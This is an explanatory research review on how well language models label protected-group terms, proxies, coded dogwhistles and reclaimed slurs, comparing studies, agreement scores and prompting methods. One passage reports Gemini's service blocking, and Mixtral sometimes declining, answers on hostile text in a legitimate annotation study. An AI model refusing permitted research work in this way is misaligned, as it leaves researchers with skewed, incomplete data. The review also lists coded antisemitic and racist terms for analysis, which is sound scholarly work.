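*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) popularized the idea that models label text better than crowdworkers. NLPGuard's designers cite it as their inspiration. The study used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate content. GPT-3.5-Turbo and crowdworkers judged, among other things, each text's relevance, topic and stance. The model's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

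This comparison is fairer than NLPGuard's in one respect. The model and the crowdworkers received the same wording, taken from the codebook that the researchers had written for their own assistants, so missing definitions can't explain the model's lead. The crowdworkers were also selected for high approval ratings and Amazon's "Master" status.

The size of the lead reflects the crowdworkers' inconsistency more than the model's accuracy. Pairs of crowdworkers agreed on only 56% of texts, compared with 79% for trained assistants. When the model judged whether texts were relevant, a yes/no question, its accuracy ranged from 83% for tweets by members of Congress down to 59% for a set of tweets from 2023, which is not far above guessing. The team attributes the low score to a lack of examples in the prompt, which led the model to misjudge tweets about particular suspended users.

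Gilardi and colleagues also measured accuracy only on texts where both trained assistants agreed on the label. This is a sensible way to get clean reference labels, but it leaves out the texts that people found hardest. NLPGuard's test included all 400 words, even the 22 on which the experts disagreed.

None of these tasks involved protected terms, and the same model has done less well where researchers have tried it on work about prejudice. Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, used GPT-3.5-Turbo to help turn answers from a survey of the Jewish community into a test for antisemitic bias in language models. They found quality problems serious enough that they advise against using the model in place of human labellers for sensitive tasks of this kind. Their task requires more interpretation than deciding whether "Jewish" refers to a religion, but their finding is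 still a good reason not to assume that a model that can sort tweets by topic can also be trusted with work that concerns bias.

### Marking groups in running text

Agreement is harder to measure in open extraction, where labellers also choose which words to mark. One labeller might mark "young people in rural areas" as a single group while another marks only "young people". Kasner and colleagues explain that Cohen's kappa does not work here, because it needs a fixed set of items that both labellers have judged.

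Most studies of this task report F1 instead, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Converted to F1 for a rough comparison, NLPGuard's results are 0.74 between GPT-3.5-Turbo and Expert 1, 0.64 between GPT-3.5-Turbo and Expert 2, and 0.84 between the two experts.

Two studies test how well software finds mentions of social groups. This task is similar to labelling protected terms but broader, because social groups can include teachers, taxpayers or the unemployed. *Who is targeted?* (2024) tested two open models, which anyone can download and run, on political discussions from Reddit. The models received a few examples in the prompt and no further training. Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 0.71 and Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.83 when compared with human labels.

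These are respectable results for models that newer ones were already overtaking in 2024. However, the two models differed by 12 points on the same task, even though they were of the same generation, so one model's good agreement with human labels is weak evidence that another model will agree as well.

The alternative is to train a smaller model on human labels. Licht and Sczepanski (2025) did this in *Detecting Group Mentions in Political Rhetoric*, using about 8,600 sentences from British party manifestos. Two research assistants highlighted every mention of a social group, including vague ones such as "those with the broadest shoulders". The researchers then trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to predict which words belong to a group mention.

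Averaged over mentions, the detector had a precision of 88% and a recall of 87%. Under a stricter rule, which counts a mention as correct only if every word matches, its F1 was 0.83. The strict rule is probably too harsh, because in roughly a quarter to almost half of the sentences where the research assistants disagreed with each other, they disagreed only about where a mention began or ended.

The detector's strict score is the same as Mixtral's on Reddit, but that doesn't make the methods equally good, because the texts, definitions and scoring all differ. Training also requires labelled sentences, which prompting doesn't. Licht and Sczepanski found that about 4,000 were enough for similar results, but that is still a lot to label by hand. The detector was less reliable on texts from other parties, on parliamentary speeches and on German manifestos. After training on the two largest parties,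 though, it needed only 176 labelled sentences from smaller parties to do as well on those.

A team that has highlighted thousands of sentences by hand can measure its detector's error rate by holding some back and testing the detector on them. Writing a prompt doesn't produce labeled sentences to test on, so a team that uses one has to check its accuracy separately.

Fixed lists also did badly on the same manifestos, where a specialist dictionary of group names had modest precision and poor recall. An earlier hand count found more than 2,700 different phrases for social groups in the manifestos of just two parties.

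### Models that mark too much

GPT-3.5-Turbo marked 29% more words than Expert 1 and 41% more than Expert 2. Newer models have also tended to mark more than humans in a related task. *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on marking the names of people, places and organisations in many languages. The models received the same guidelines as the human labellers, and the researchers deliberately did not try to improve the prompt.

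On a set of texts translated into several languages, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite usually marked 30% to 90% more names than people did. In the English version, people marked 682 names and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262, so the model's precision was at most 54%, even if it found all 682. Many of the extra items seem to have been general references to organisations rather than names.

The best of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4, had an average F1 of 0.497, compared with 0.741 between human labellers. The models also missed finer points of the guidelines, such as the difference between a nationality and a place. That mistake would matter for protected terms, since "Korean" refers to a group of people and "Korea" refers to a place.

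The excess may be a different size for protected terms than for names, and it doesn't appear in every language. In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30% to 60% fewer names than people did. People can also mark too many words, since NLPGuard's crowdworkers marked even more than GPT-3.5-Turbo. The safest conclusion is that a model's total can be far from a human total in either direction, even when both follow the same rules. Researchers should check a model's count of protected terms against human labels before reporting it.

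Results are mixed for the broader task of marking passages of text. Kasner and colleagues found only moderate agreement between models and people across their three tasks, which also included finding translation errors and propaganda techniques. But the models made mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test. Low agreement with one set of human labels can mean that the model is wrong or that the task allows a lot of disagreement, and the researchers had to read the labels to find out which.

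### Would a newer model do better?

Almost all the evidence on labelling protected terms comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now very old. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) measured how much better later models perform on a different labelling task. In this test, called ContentBench, models classify 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research as sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions or statements about procedure.

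GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 79.6% of the reference labels on the 500 posts split equally among all five categories. The best cheap models from 2024 and 2025 matched about 97% to 99% on the full set, which adds 500 posts chosen because GPT-3.5-Turbo had mislabeled them. Several of these models could label 50,000 posts for under $2. Haman ran the tests in September 2025, and models have improved since.

The reference labels came from other models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each labelled every post, and two of the three had also written the posts. Haman kept only the posts on which all three agreed, then read through the results to catch obvious mistakes. The comparison therefore measures how well cheap models agree with expensive ones on clear cases, which may be quite different from how well they agree with people on unclear ones.

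Four of the five highest-scoring models were from Google and the fifth was from OpenAI, so their scores may have benefited from similarity to the models that set the labels. But models from Zhipu and Alibaba, which did not help set the labels, also scored above 98%. The improvement over GPT-3.5-Turbo is too large and too widespread to be an artefact of the labels.

It is less clear how much of that improvement would carry over to protected terms. Sarcasm was by far the hardest category, with an average recall of 52% across all 59 models, compared with at least 93% for each of the other categories. Recognising that "deaf" refers to disability doesn't require detecting sarcasm, so the gap between old and new models could be smaller for protected terms. Small models are still far behind. Llama 3.2 3B, which Magu and colleagues used to extract group names from toxic text, got 76% of the balanced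 posts right and only 4% of the difficult sarcastic ones.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the NLPGuard test with a model from 2025 or 2026. A newer model would probably make fewer plain mistakes, such as missing a word that both experts marked. Improvement is limited, though, because the experts disagreed with each other on 22 words. A model that agreed with Expert 1 as often as Expert 2 did would cut its disagreements with Expert 1 from 43 to 22. Getting far below 22 would mean copying that one person's judgement.

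A better model would not fix the prompt's loose wording. To find out whether the model or the wording causes the extra words, someone would have to run both models with the original prompt and again with one that explicitly excludes proxy terms.

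## What happens when a word is ambiguous, coded or only hints at a group?

Many words, such as "black", refer to a group in some sentences and not in others. "Christian" can refer to a believer or be a first name. Other words, such as "headscarf", suggest a group without naming it. A few, such as "cosmopolitan", can have a hostile meaning that only some readers recognise.

Language models handle ordinary ambiguity fairly well when given the sentence containing the word. Whether to count proxy terms depends mostly on what the researcher wants to measure. Coded terms are the hardest, but models label them much more accurately when given the hidden meaning.

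### Words with more than one sense

NLPGuard labels each word without its sentence, so "black" gets the same label wherever it appears. When Greco and colleagues repeated the labelling with up to ten example sentences per word, 75% of the labels overlapped with the originals. If the other 25% changed, adding context changed more labels than replacing the model with a human expert would, since GPT-3.5-Turbo and Expert 1 differed on only about 11% of words. The comparison is rough because the 25% may include changes from one protected category to another, which the 11% leaves out.

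The team doesn't explain whether the model gave one label per sentence or one label per word after reading all ten sentences. One label per word wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because if five of the sentences for "black" are about colleagues and five are about desks, any single label is wrong for half of them.

Word sense disambiguation means deciding which meaning a word has in a given sentence. Traditional systems choose from the senses listed in a dictionary or in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. This works badly for protected terms, because a word can mean much the same thing whether or not it describes people, as "Asian" does in "Asian visitors" and "Asian cuisine". Udagawa and colleagues found no existing list of senses that separates these uses, so they wrote their own definitions.

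### How the IBM pipeline works

The IBM team took its ten classes from the diversity policies of several international companies. It used Mixtral models to suggest keywords and then edited the list by hand. Of the 97 keywords, 63 are for nationality, seven for race and ethnicity, and five for religion. The keywords for diet ("vegan" and "vegetarian") and place of residence ("rural", "suburban" and "urban") are demographic terms but not protected ones, because neither class is among the Equality Act's nine characteristics.

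Each keyword has a short definition, called a gloss, that completes the phrase "a person ...". Examples are "of Afghan nationality", "who believes in Buddhism" and "who is economically poor". A gloss only has to separate uses of the word that describe people from all other uses, so it doesn't have to capture the word's full meaning.

The team then built the labeller in three steps:

1. They took 1,000 random sentences containing each keyword from Common Crawl, about 97,000 in total.
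2. They gave each sentence to Mixtral-8x22B, along with the keyword and its gloss. The model had to explain briefly how the sentence used the keyword and then answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Making it explain first consistently improved the answers.
3. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to reproduce Mixtral's answers. It reads the sentence, the keyword and the gloss, and predicts whether the keyword refers to people who fit the gloss.

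The small classifier, Gloss-RoBERTa, makes the method practical. The team wanted to label sentences from more than three million web documents, and using a large model to label each one would have been slow and expensive.

The prompt allows "yes" only for a clear reference to a person or people who fit the gloss. Any other use, including references to animals, objects or events, gets a "no". The table paraphrases some of the published examples.

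| Keyword | Refers to people | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| vegan | a wife who is vegan | vegan nail colour |
| blind | advocates for the blind | being blind to our own mistakes |
| poor | helping the poor in Ghana | poor reviews |
| female | a female yoga instructor | female fireflies |
| Christian | a joy for a Christian | a photographer named Christian |
| rural | rural children | roads in rural areas |

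These are probably among the easier cases, since Mixtral and Gloss-RoBERTa agreed on all of them. A fixed list, or any method that gives each word a single label, would still get half of them wrong.

### How good are the IBM labels?

Udagawa and colleagues found that Cohen's kappa between Mixtral and Gloss-RoBERTa averaged about 0.59 across all the keywords. This is at the low end of the range for comparisons involving people (0.56 to 0.70), which they measured on only a small set of attributes. They conclude that their models work at "near human-like levels".

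That is a fair description, but the human level is not very high. How many mistakes it implies depends on how often a keyword refers to people. If a keyword refers to people in half of its sentences, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.59 means two labellers disagree on about one sentence in five. If it refers to people in 90% of them, chance agreement is 82%, and the same kappa means disagreement on only about one in fourteen. The team doesn't publish the raw agreement, precision or recall, so it is hard to tell which keywords are safe to use.

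People may have disagreed partly because the rule is vague. "Chinese investors" could be individuals or companies, and a "black neighbourhood" is a place described by the race of its residents. The team acknowledges that some sentences are ambiguous even to people, that Gloss-RoBERTa struggles with several attributes, and that the task needs clearer criteria. A written rule for companies and places would probably help with sentences like these, but a larger model might not.

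### Counting "unsure" as "no"

Unlike NLPGuard's prompt, IBM's has an "unsure" option for references that are "unclear, indirect, or implicit". The team counted every "unsure" as "no". This makes the "yes" labels more reliable but lowers recall, because some of the unclear or indirect references are real.

Suppose a news report describes vandalism at a Jewish cemetery. The keyword "Jewish" describes a place here, so the model would probably answer "no" or "unsure", and either answer removes the sentence. That suits IBM's aim of studying how web pages portray people, but a researcher measuring hostility towards Jews would lose a relevant sentence.

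The paper doesn't report how often Mixtral answered "unsure", so the size of the loss is unknown. The loss could also vary between groups. If writers usually mention vegans directly but mention poor people through phrases like "poor areas", the pipeline will miss a larger share of the references to poor people.

Merging the answers also makes the decision hard to reverse. Gloss-RoBERTa learned only two labels, so its users can't pick out the doubtful sentences and treat them differently. If the team had kept all three answers, a researcher could have counted "unsure" first as "yes" and then as "no" to see whether the results changed.

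The keyword list probably lowers recall more than the "unsure" rule does. Word sense disambiguation uses context to remove false matches from a keyword search, but it can't add sentences that the search missed. The class for gender and sexuality contains only "female", "male", "nonbinary", "queer" and "trans", so a sentence about a gay man or a pregnant woman never reaches Mixtral if it contains no keyword from the list.

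Models can misread a word even when they see the whole text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) gave eight open models 11,315 Twitter posts and asked whether each was antisemitic. That task differs from labelling protected terms, but some of the mistakes were about what a word referred to. Models flagged posts containing the name "Kiké", which resembles a slur for Jews, and posts in which the slur was a typo for "likes". They also flagged news reports and quotations because of the offensive words in them. A narrower question about whether the word refers to Jewish people, like the one in IBM's prompt, might prevent the mistakes with the name and the typo. It would not help with the quotations, where the word does refer to Jews and the model misjudges the writer's attitude.

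### Should proxy terms count?

"Headscarf" has no second sense to rule out. It means a piece of cloth in every sentence, and GPT-3.5-Turbo still labelled it as religion.

The best reason to count proxy terms is that they can reveal indirect discrimination, in which a rule that mentions no group still puts one at a disadvantage. A hiring tool that marked down applications mentioning a headscarf or a mosque would disadvantage Muslims without using the word "Muslim". An audit that looked only for names of groups would miss this. Language models can help by suggesting proxies that an auditor might not think of, such as a college that mainly admits women or a hairstyle worn mostly by Black people.

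Almost any word can hint at a group. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), GPT-4o guessed people's political alignment from what they wrote, including texts on general topics. The researchers scored each word by GPT-4o's average confidence across all the texts containing it. Guesses tended to be more accurate for texts with higher-scoring words, which included everyday words with no explicit political meaning.

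Political opinions are a special category under the GDPR. If a proxy term is any word that helps a model infer such a category, a list of proxy terms would have to include many of these everyday words. Any cut-off would be arbitrary because the scores rise gradually. A word could also score highly partly because of the text around it, since GPT-4o appears to have relied on how people used the words and what they used them with.

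Proxy terms can also add stereotypes to the word list. GPT-3.5-Turbo's explanation for "headscarf" linked it to Islam in particular, but some Christian and Jewish women also cover their hair for religious reasons, and other people wear headscarves after chemotherapy or because they like them. Greco and colleagues warn that a model may connect words with protected attributes because of stereotypes in its training data.

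It would be worse than the "headscarf" example if a model labelled "terrorist" as religion or "welfare" as race, because the list would present a prejudice as part of the word's meaning. Someone who reused the list to count mentions of Muslims would then count every report containing the word "terrorist". NLPGuard requires an explanation with each label, which makes such mistakes easier to spot, but the explanation is lost if someone copies only the words and categories into a dictionary.

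Both arguments are sound, but neither settles how a model should label "headscarf" in general. That decision has to be in the codebook, the written definitions and rules that labellers follow. Otherwise the model will treat each word separately, and possibly inconsistently.

The simplest rule is to give proxy terms their own label, so that "Muslim" counts as naming a religion and "headscarf" as hinting at one. An auditor looking for hidden discrimination can then use both labels, while someone counting mentions of Muslims can use only the first. The codebook can limit proxies to certain categories, such as religious dress and places of worship, so that the list doesn't grow indefinitely.

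When the data record people's actual groups, a researcher can also require evidence that a suspected proxy is linked to a group. The online biographies that Greco and colleagues used record each person's gender, so it would be easy to check whether a word appears much more often in women's biographies than in men's. A stereotype with no basis in the data would fail that test. Most collections of text don't record this information, so a restricted list is often the best option.

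### Words with a hidden meaning

Almost anyone can see why "headscarf" might suggest a religion, but only some readers see which group a coded term refers to. Researchers call these terms dogwhistles, because one audience hears a message that the rest do not. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a 2019 speech in which the US senator Josh Hawley attacked "the cosmopolitan elite". Many listeners would take this as criticism of well-travelled people, while others recognise it as an attack on Jews. Coded terms also let speakers deny that they meant a group, because they never named it.

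A coded word such as "cosmopolitan" can have two meanings in one sentence, depending on who reads it. This undermines the assumption in word sense disambiguation that a word has the same meaning for every reader of a sentence, as "blind" does in "blind date". It also makes human labels less dependable as a reference, because a labeller who doesn't know the coded meaning will honestly answer that "cosmopolitan" refers to no group.

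Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 coded expressions in English, mostly from the United States. Only some of them stand in for the name of a group. Some of these rely on a stereotype, such as "cosmopolitan" for Jews, and others use a person's name, such as "George Soros", also for Jews. The glossary also includes the policy slogan "law and order" and the phrase "wonder-working power", which signals that the speaker is an evangelical Christian. A codebook for protected terms would have to specify which of these kinds to include.

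An audit can also miss coded terms before the labelling starts. In one study, researchers filled the gaps in 237 hateful sentence templates with ordinary group names, slurs or coded terms. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, gave the sentences with coded terms lower toxicity scores than the others. If "cosmopolitan" doesn't affect a classifier's output, NLPGuard will probably never send the word to the language model for labelling.

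### Can models explain coded terms?

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They asked it what each term in the glossary meant, using 12 versions of the prompt, and one of the researchers read all 5,760 answers. With a plain question, 8.5% of answers contained the hidden meaning. This rose to 29.6% when the prompt asked what the term "secretly" means, 43.7% when it instead added a definition of a dogwhistle to the plain question, and 54.3% when it did both.

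GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning of 80% of the terms at least once, but often only when prompted in the right way. A researcher who asks a neutral question, as NLPGuard does, could easily conclude that a model can't identify a term's hidden meaning when a different prompt would have produced it.

However, every term in the test was coded, and the word "secretly" reveals that, so the higher figures are not detection rates. The test doesn't measure how often GPT-3 would assign a secret meaning to a word that has none, which is what matters when most of the words on a list are not coded.

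GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 56.0% of answers about coded terms from politics and other formal settings, but in only 29.4% of answers about terms from the internet. Among the larger groups of terms, it was worst at those aimed at transgender people. The researchers suggest that many of these terms are recent and that some are emoji people put in their profiles. Labels from such a model would make some groups appear to attract less coded abuse than they do.

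The same study included a very small check of GPT-4 on real messages. GPT-4 correctly explained "cosmopolitan" and "inner city", the second of which can be a coded reference to Black people. It recognised "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil", as white supremacist but gave a false explanation.

### Can models find them in a sentence?

*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), by Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, is a larger test of the models available around 2023. The researchers used 100 sentences from the glossary, Reddit and the US Congress. Of these, 50 contained a coded term and 25 contained one of the same words in its innocent sense. Each model had to decide whether a coded term was present and, if so, pick it out and define it. The table gives the accuracy of 62 crowdworkers and of the two best models, which had a few worked examples in their prompts.

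| Task | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a coded term present? | 66.8% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Which term is it? | 49.0% | 71.1% | 75.5% |
| What does it mean? | 47.3% | 67.0% | 73.5% |

The models clearly outperformed the crowdworkers, even though the crowdworkers had the easier format of choosing terms and definitions from a list. But coded terms are meant to escape the public's notice, so members of the public are a weak comparison. The researchers did not test experts, and they concluded that the models were still unreliable.

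Accuracy also fell as the questions became more specific. Sometimes a model correctly answered that a coded term was present but picked out a merely provocative phrase instead. That counts as an error when labelling protected terms, because a label has to identify the right word and the right group.

The model did better when the researchers gave it a term, its hidden meaning and about ten sentences that used the term, then asked it to pick out the coded uses. This is close to IBM's method, with the hidden meaning as the gloss. On 124 examples covering 13 terms, GPT-4 reached 96.2% precision when the researchers kept only the answers that stayed the same over repeated runs, but recall was lower.

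The researchers then ran GPT-4 on 100,000 passages and kept 16,550 as coded, covering 298 terms. A hand check of 400 of these found a precision of 85.3%. The drop is unsurprising because the new material covered many more terms. Some of the mistakes also came from the glossary, which defines "terrorist" only as a coded attack on Muslims, while some Reddit users applied it to liberals. Counting those cases as correct raises precision to 89.4%.

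In most of the remaining errors, the speaker was discussing a coded meaning without endorsing it. For example, a member of Congress warned that the campaign against terrorism could become a war against Islam. Including this passage would be an error in a study of prejudice, but someone counting references to Muslims might want to keep it.

The hand check covered only passages that GPT-4 had accepted, so it doesn't show how many coded uses the model missed. Other passages got no answer because Gemini's service blocked responses involving words such as "terrorists" and "groomers", even after the researchers turned off its adjustable safety filters, and Mixtral sometimes declined to answer. These gaps are concentrated in the most hostile text, and possibly affect some groups more than others.

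### Newer results

*IYKYK*, by de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), tested seven open models on the private vocabulary of two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and Incels, which is hostile to women. Much of this vocabulary names no protected group; "gymcel", for instance, is about exercise. For each forum, the models judged 3,050 words that specialist researchers had already labelled. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront.

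The gap between Llama's scores on the two forums is misleading. On Incels, 1,401 of the 3,050 words were private vocabulary, so a program that marked every word would score 63%. On Stormfront only 399 were, and the same program would score 23%. Llama scored lower on Stormfront but improved on that baseline by much more.

Full instructions, which named the forum and gave examples of what to count, raised F1 by about 10 points over a bare definition. Adding posts that used the word increased recall but reduced precision, because the models labeled more words as coded, sometimes wrongly. Context helped much more when the models were defining words already known to be coded. For Incels, the share of correct definitions rose from 44.7% without context to 90.3% with full instructions and ten posts.

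Definitions help in some tests but not in others. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (2026), Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-4o and a small Llama model to sort reports of antisemitic incidents into types. Defining each type helped most with rhetoric, such as old antisemitic myths, while worked examples helped more with acts such as assault. But when Patel and colleagues added a widely used definition of antisemitism to a simple prompt, most of their models did no better or slightly worse. One possible reason is that a general definition doesn't explain what a coded term such as "cosmopolitan" means, whereas a definition of the term itself does.

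Even these recent studies used models from 2024 or early 2025. Current models very likely recognise more coded terms, partly because the glossary has been public since 2023 and may be in their training data. For the same reason, a high score on the glossary would be weak evidence that a model can recognise a term nobody has documented yet.

In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested the harder task of finding coded terms that a system hasn't been given. They gave several systems a fifth of the known coded terms and a large collection of posts, then scored how well each system found the rest. They used F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. The best score was 23.3 out of 100 on a Reddit collection in which every post contained a coded term, and 4.6 on seven million tweets, which are closer to ordinary text.

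One small Llama model found 60% of the hidden terms in the tweets, but only about 1% of its suggestions were on the reference list. The true share of correct suggestions may be somewhat higher, because a new coded term that was missing from the list would have counted as a mistake. A large current model would probably do better, since the language models in the study were all small. But the systems missed emoji, ordinary phrases such as "Federal Reserve", and recent inventions such as "jogger", which became a coded term for Black people after white men killed Ahmaud Arbery while he was out running in 2020. A fixed list is also likely to lack these kinds of term. For now, someone who follows these communities has to supply the new terms and their meanings before a model can reliably sort the coded uses from the innocent ones.

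## How do models label slurs, including reclaimed ones?

A slur places someone in a group and also expresses a view of that group, usually contempt. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction. A single yes/no label therefore combines the questions of whether the word refers to a protected group and whether this use of it is hostile. All four combinations of answers are possible, and different uses of "queer" fit three of them.

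| Example | Refers to a protected group? | Hostile? |
|---|---|---|
| a queer film festival | Yes | No |
| "queer" shouted at a stranger | Yes | Yes |
| a queer noise in the attic | No | No |
| "bastard" shouted at a stranger | No | Yes |

Identifying the group a slur targets is usually easier than judging whether the slur is used as an insult. Dorn and colleagues identify the group by replacing the slur with its neutral counterpart, such as "lesbian" for a slur against lesbians. Whether the slur is an insult depends on who is speaking, to whom and why, which is often unclear from a short text.

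### What goes wrong with one label

If a model answers "None" for the n-word because it treats the word only as an insult, a count of references to Black people misses mentions on the most hostile pages, and the collection looks less hostile than it is. The error is largest for the groups most often targeted with slurs.

The opposite mistake is to treat a slur as an ordinary identity term, like "Muslim" or "deaf". NLPGuard would then remove the slur from the training data, and a toxicity classifier would lose some of its clearest examples of abuse.

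Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, avoid both mistakes by dividing their word list into three parts: neutral identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", slurs and other possibly offensive names for groups, and swear words that refer to no group. They then trained a toxicity classifier on tweets with a method that discourages it from relying on listed words. The classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless tweets that contained swearing, but its overall accuracy fell, from 94.2% to 89.7% when the method covered only the swear words. Accuracy also fell when the method covered all three parts, though that result doesn't isolate the effect of the slurs.

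Their data also show that classifiers learn to treat these words as abuse because they have few harmless examples to learn from. The test set had 553 tweets containing a slur or another possibly offensive group name. The published scores imply that at most 14 of these had a non-toxic label, and an ordinary classifier flagged 86% of those as toxic.

Some published lists mix slurs with ordinary group names. The table of slurs in *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, includes "trans", "LGBTQ" and "queer" next to words that are nearly always abusive. If a researcher used that table as reference labels, a model that correctly treated "trans" as a neutral identity term would be marked wrong. *HateCheck* (2020), the earlier test set that *GPT-HateCheck* builds on, tests reclaimed uses separately from hateful ones. Its designers also asked members of the groups concerned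 whether the reclaimed examples were realistic.

### Reclaimed slurs and the identity of the speaker

When members of a group reclaim a slur, the word still refers to the group, and only the label for hostility changes. A researcher who is only counting mentions of gay people can therefore ignore reclamation, but it matters to anyone who uses the labels to measure abuse or decide which posts to remove.

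Dorn and colleagues tested how much a speaker's identity affects whether a post containing a slur is judged harmful. They took 109 sentences from tweets by non-binary authors, replaced the slur in each with others from a list of eight, and asked six transgender and non-binary people to label the resulting posts. The labellers rated 15.5% of the posts as harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and 82.4% if the author did not. The instructions account for part of this gap, because most of their criteria for harm applied only to authors outside the group. The text was the same in both cases, so no model could reproduce both sets of labels from the text alone.

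The models in that study, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, did badly even when the prompt said that the author belonged to the group and gave worked examples. With that help, at most 40% of the posts that each model flagged were harmful according to the labellers. With a basic prompt, the models' harm scores depended much more on the slur itself than the human scores did. The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, but no more than 5% of the variation in the human ones. These models are now very old, so the exact scores are mostly of historical interest.

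Giving a model more information about the author has not reliably helped it recognize reclaimed slurs. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta et al., 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams built systems to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms in English, Spanish and Italian posts. For Spanish and Italian, teams could also use the biographies on the authors' profiles. More than half of the systems that teams ran both with and without the biographies did worse with them, and the largest gain was about 0.03 in F1. Some teams blamed uninformative biographies such as "Music lover". Most of the systems were small trained classifiers, which may not use such information well, but the one built on Claude 4.5 Haiku gained only 0.01 in Italian and lost 0.01 in Spanish.

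Privacy is also a good reason to limit this approach. A system that guesses whether an author is gay or Black to interpret a slur correctly has to collect information that privacy law treats as sensitive.

### The IYKYK corpus

If the author's identity is unknown, researchers can at least ask members of the targeted group how they read a post. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) did this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* for 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (the slur against gay men) and the b-word. Their collection, the IYKYK corpus, was published in April 2026 and is unrelated to the study of extremist forums that shares its name.

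The team recruited 21 labellers through organisations for Black people, queer people and women in AI. Each labeller chose one slur that a community of theirs had reclaimed. They answered seven questions about each post, including these:

- If the author belongs to the group, is the slur reclaimed, and if so, does it express pride in the group or camaraderie within it?
- Without assuming anything about the author, is the use derogatory?
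- Whom does the slur target?
- Should a moderation system report the post as hate speech if the author belongs to the group, and if the author doesn't?

The labellers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word, where 0.80 would count as high. These figures closely match the averages over all seven questions, including an optional one with almost no agreement, so it helps to look at the most relevant questions separately.

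| | F-word | N-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, overall | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Alpha, "reclaimed or not?" | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Alpha, "derogatory or not?" | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Pairs of labellers who disagree on "derogatory" | 36% | 40% | 29% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 49% | 50% | 43% |

The last two rows follow from the published alphas and label counts. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the n-word, 46% of the answers were "derogatory", so two people answering at random in those proportions would disagree about half the time. An alpha of 0.19 means actual disagreement was 81% of the chance level, or about 40% of cases.

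### What low agreement means for a correct label

With agreement this low, a different group of labellers from the same community would often have produced a different majority label for the same post. A model could match one Black labeller perfectly and still disagree with another on 40% of the n-word posts. Its score against the majority label therefore depends on who was in the group as well as on how well it interprets the posts.

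Some of the disagreement comes from missing context. Two people gave opposite labels to a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other found it meaningless. Other disagreements come from people's experience. One trans interviewee saw the f-slur as belonging to gay men who are not trans, and so didn't consider it theirs to reclaim. More context might settle disagreements like the one over the lemonade post, but it wouldn't settle those that come from experience.

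The study's design probably lowered agreement too. The team gave the labellers no training, and some found it hard to imagine certain posts as reclaimed. Dorn and colleagues gave their labellers a detailed definition of harm and reported a kappa of 0.80 when a post's author belonged to the group the slur targets and 0.60 when the author didn't. Those figures cover different slurs and a different question, but they suggest that clear instructions can produce much more agreement. Instructions can also raise agreement by settling in advance questions on which the labellers would otherwise have disagreed.

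The wording of the question also matters. Labellers called the n-word reclaimed in 73% of their answers when assuming the author was Black, and derogatory in 46% when not making that assumption. These figures add up to 119%, so in at least 19% of cases the same person called the same use both reclaimed and derogatory. These labellers therefore did not treat the two labels as opposites.

Keeping every labeller's answer and reporting the split, such as "four of six called this derogatory", would be more informative than the single label "derogatory". It would also let researchers separate the clear posts from the contested ones. They would still need to choose labellers carefully, since members of the group can disagree.

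### Models tested on the same posts

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight AI systems on the corpus. Four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat, their name for a Llama model trained on chatbot conversations. The other four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. They also included Google's older Perspective classifier for comparison.

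Systems that could write answers received the post and the slur, then labelled the use as "reclaimed" or "derogatory" and gave a short reason. Chance and Chang converted the other systems' output to these labels. For example, a post that LlamaGuard 3 marked as unsafe counted as "derogatory". The reference label was the labellers' majority answer to the question about reclamation.

No system matched the labellers reliably. Across all three slurs, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have matched the reference label on about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only with definitions in the prompt.

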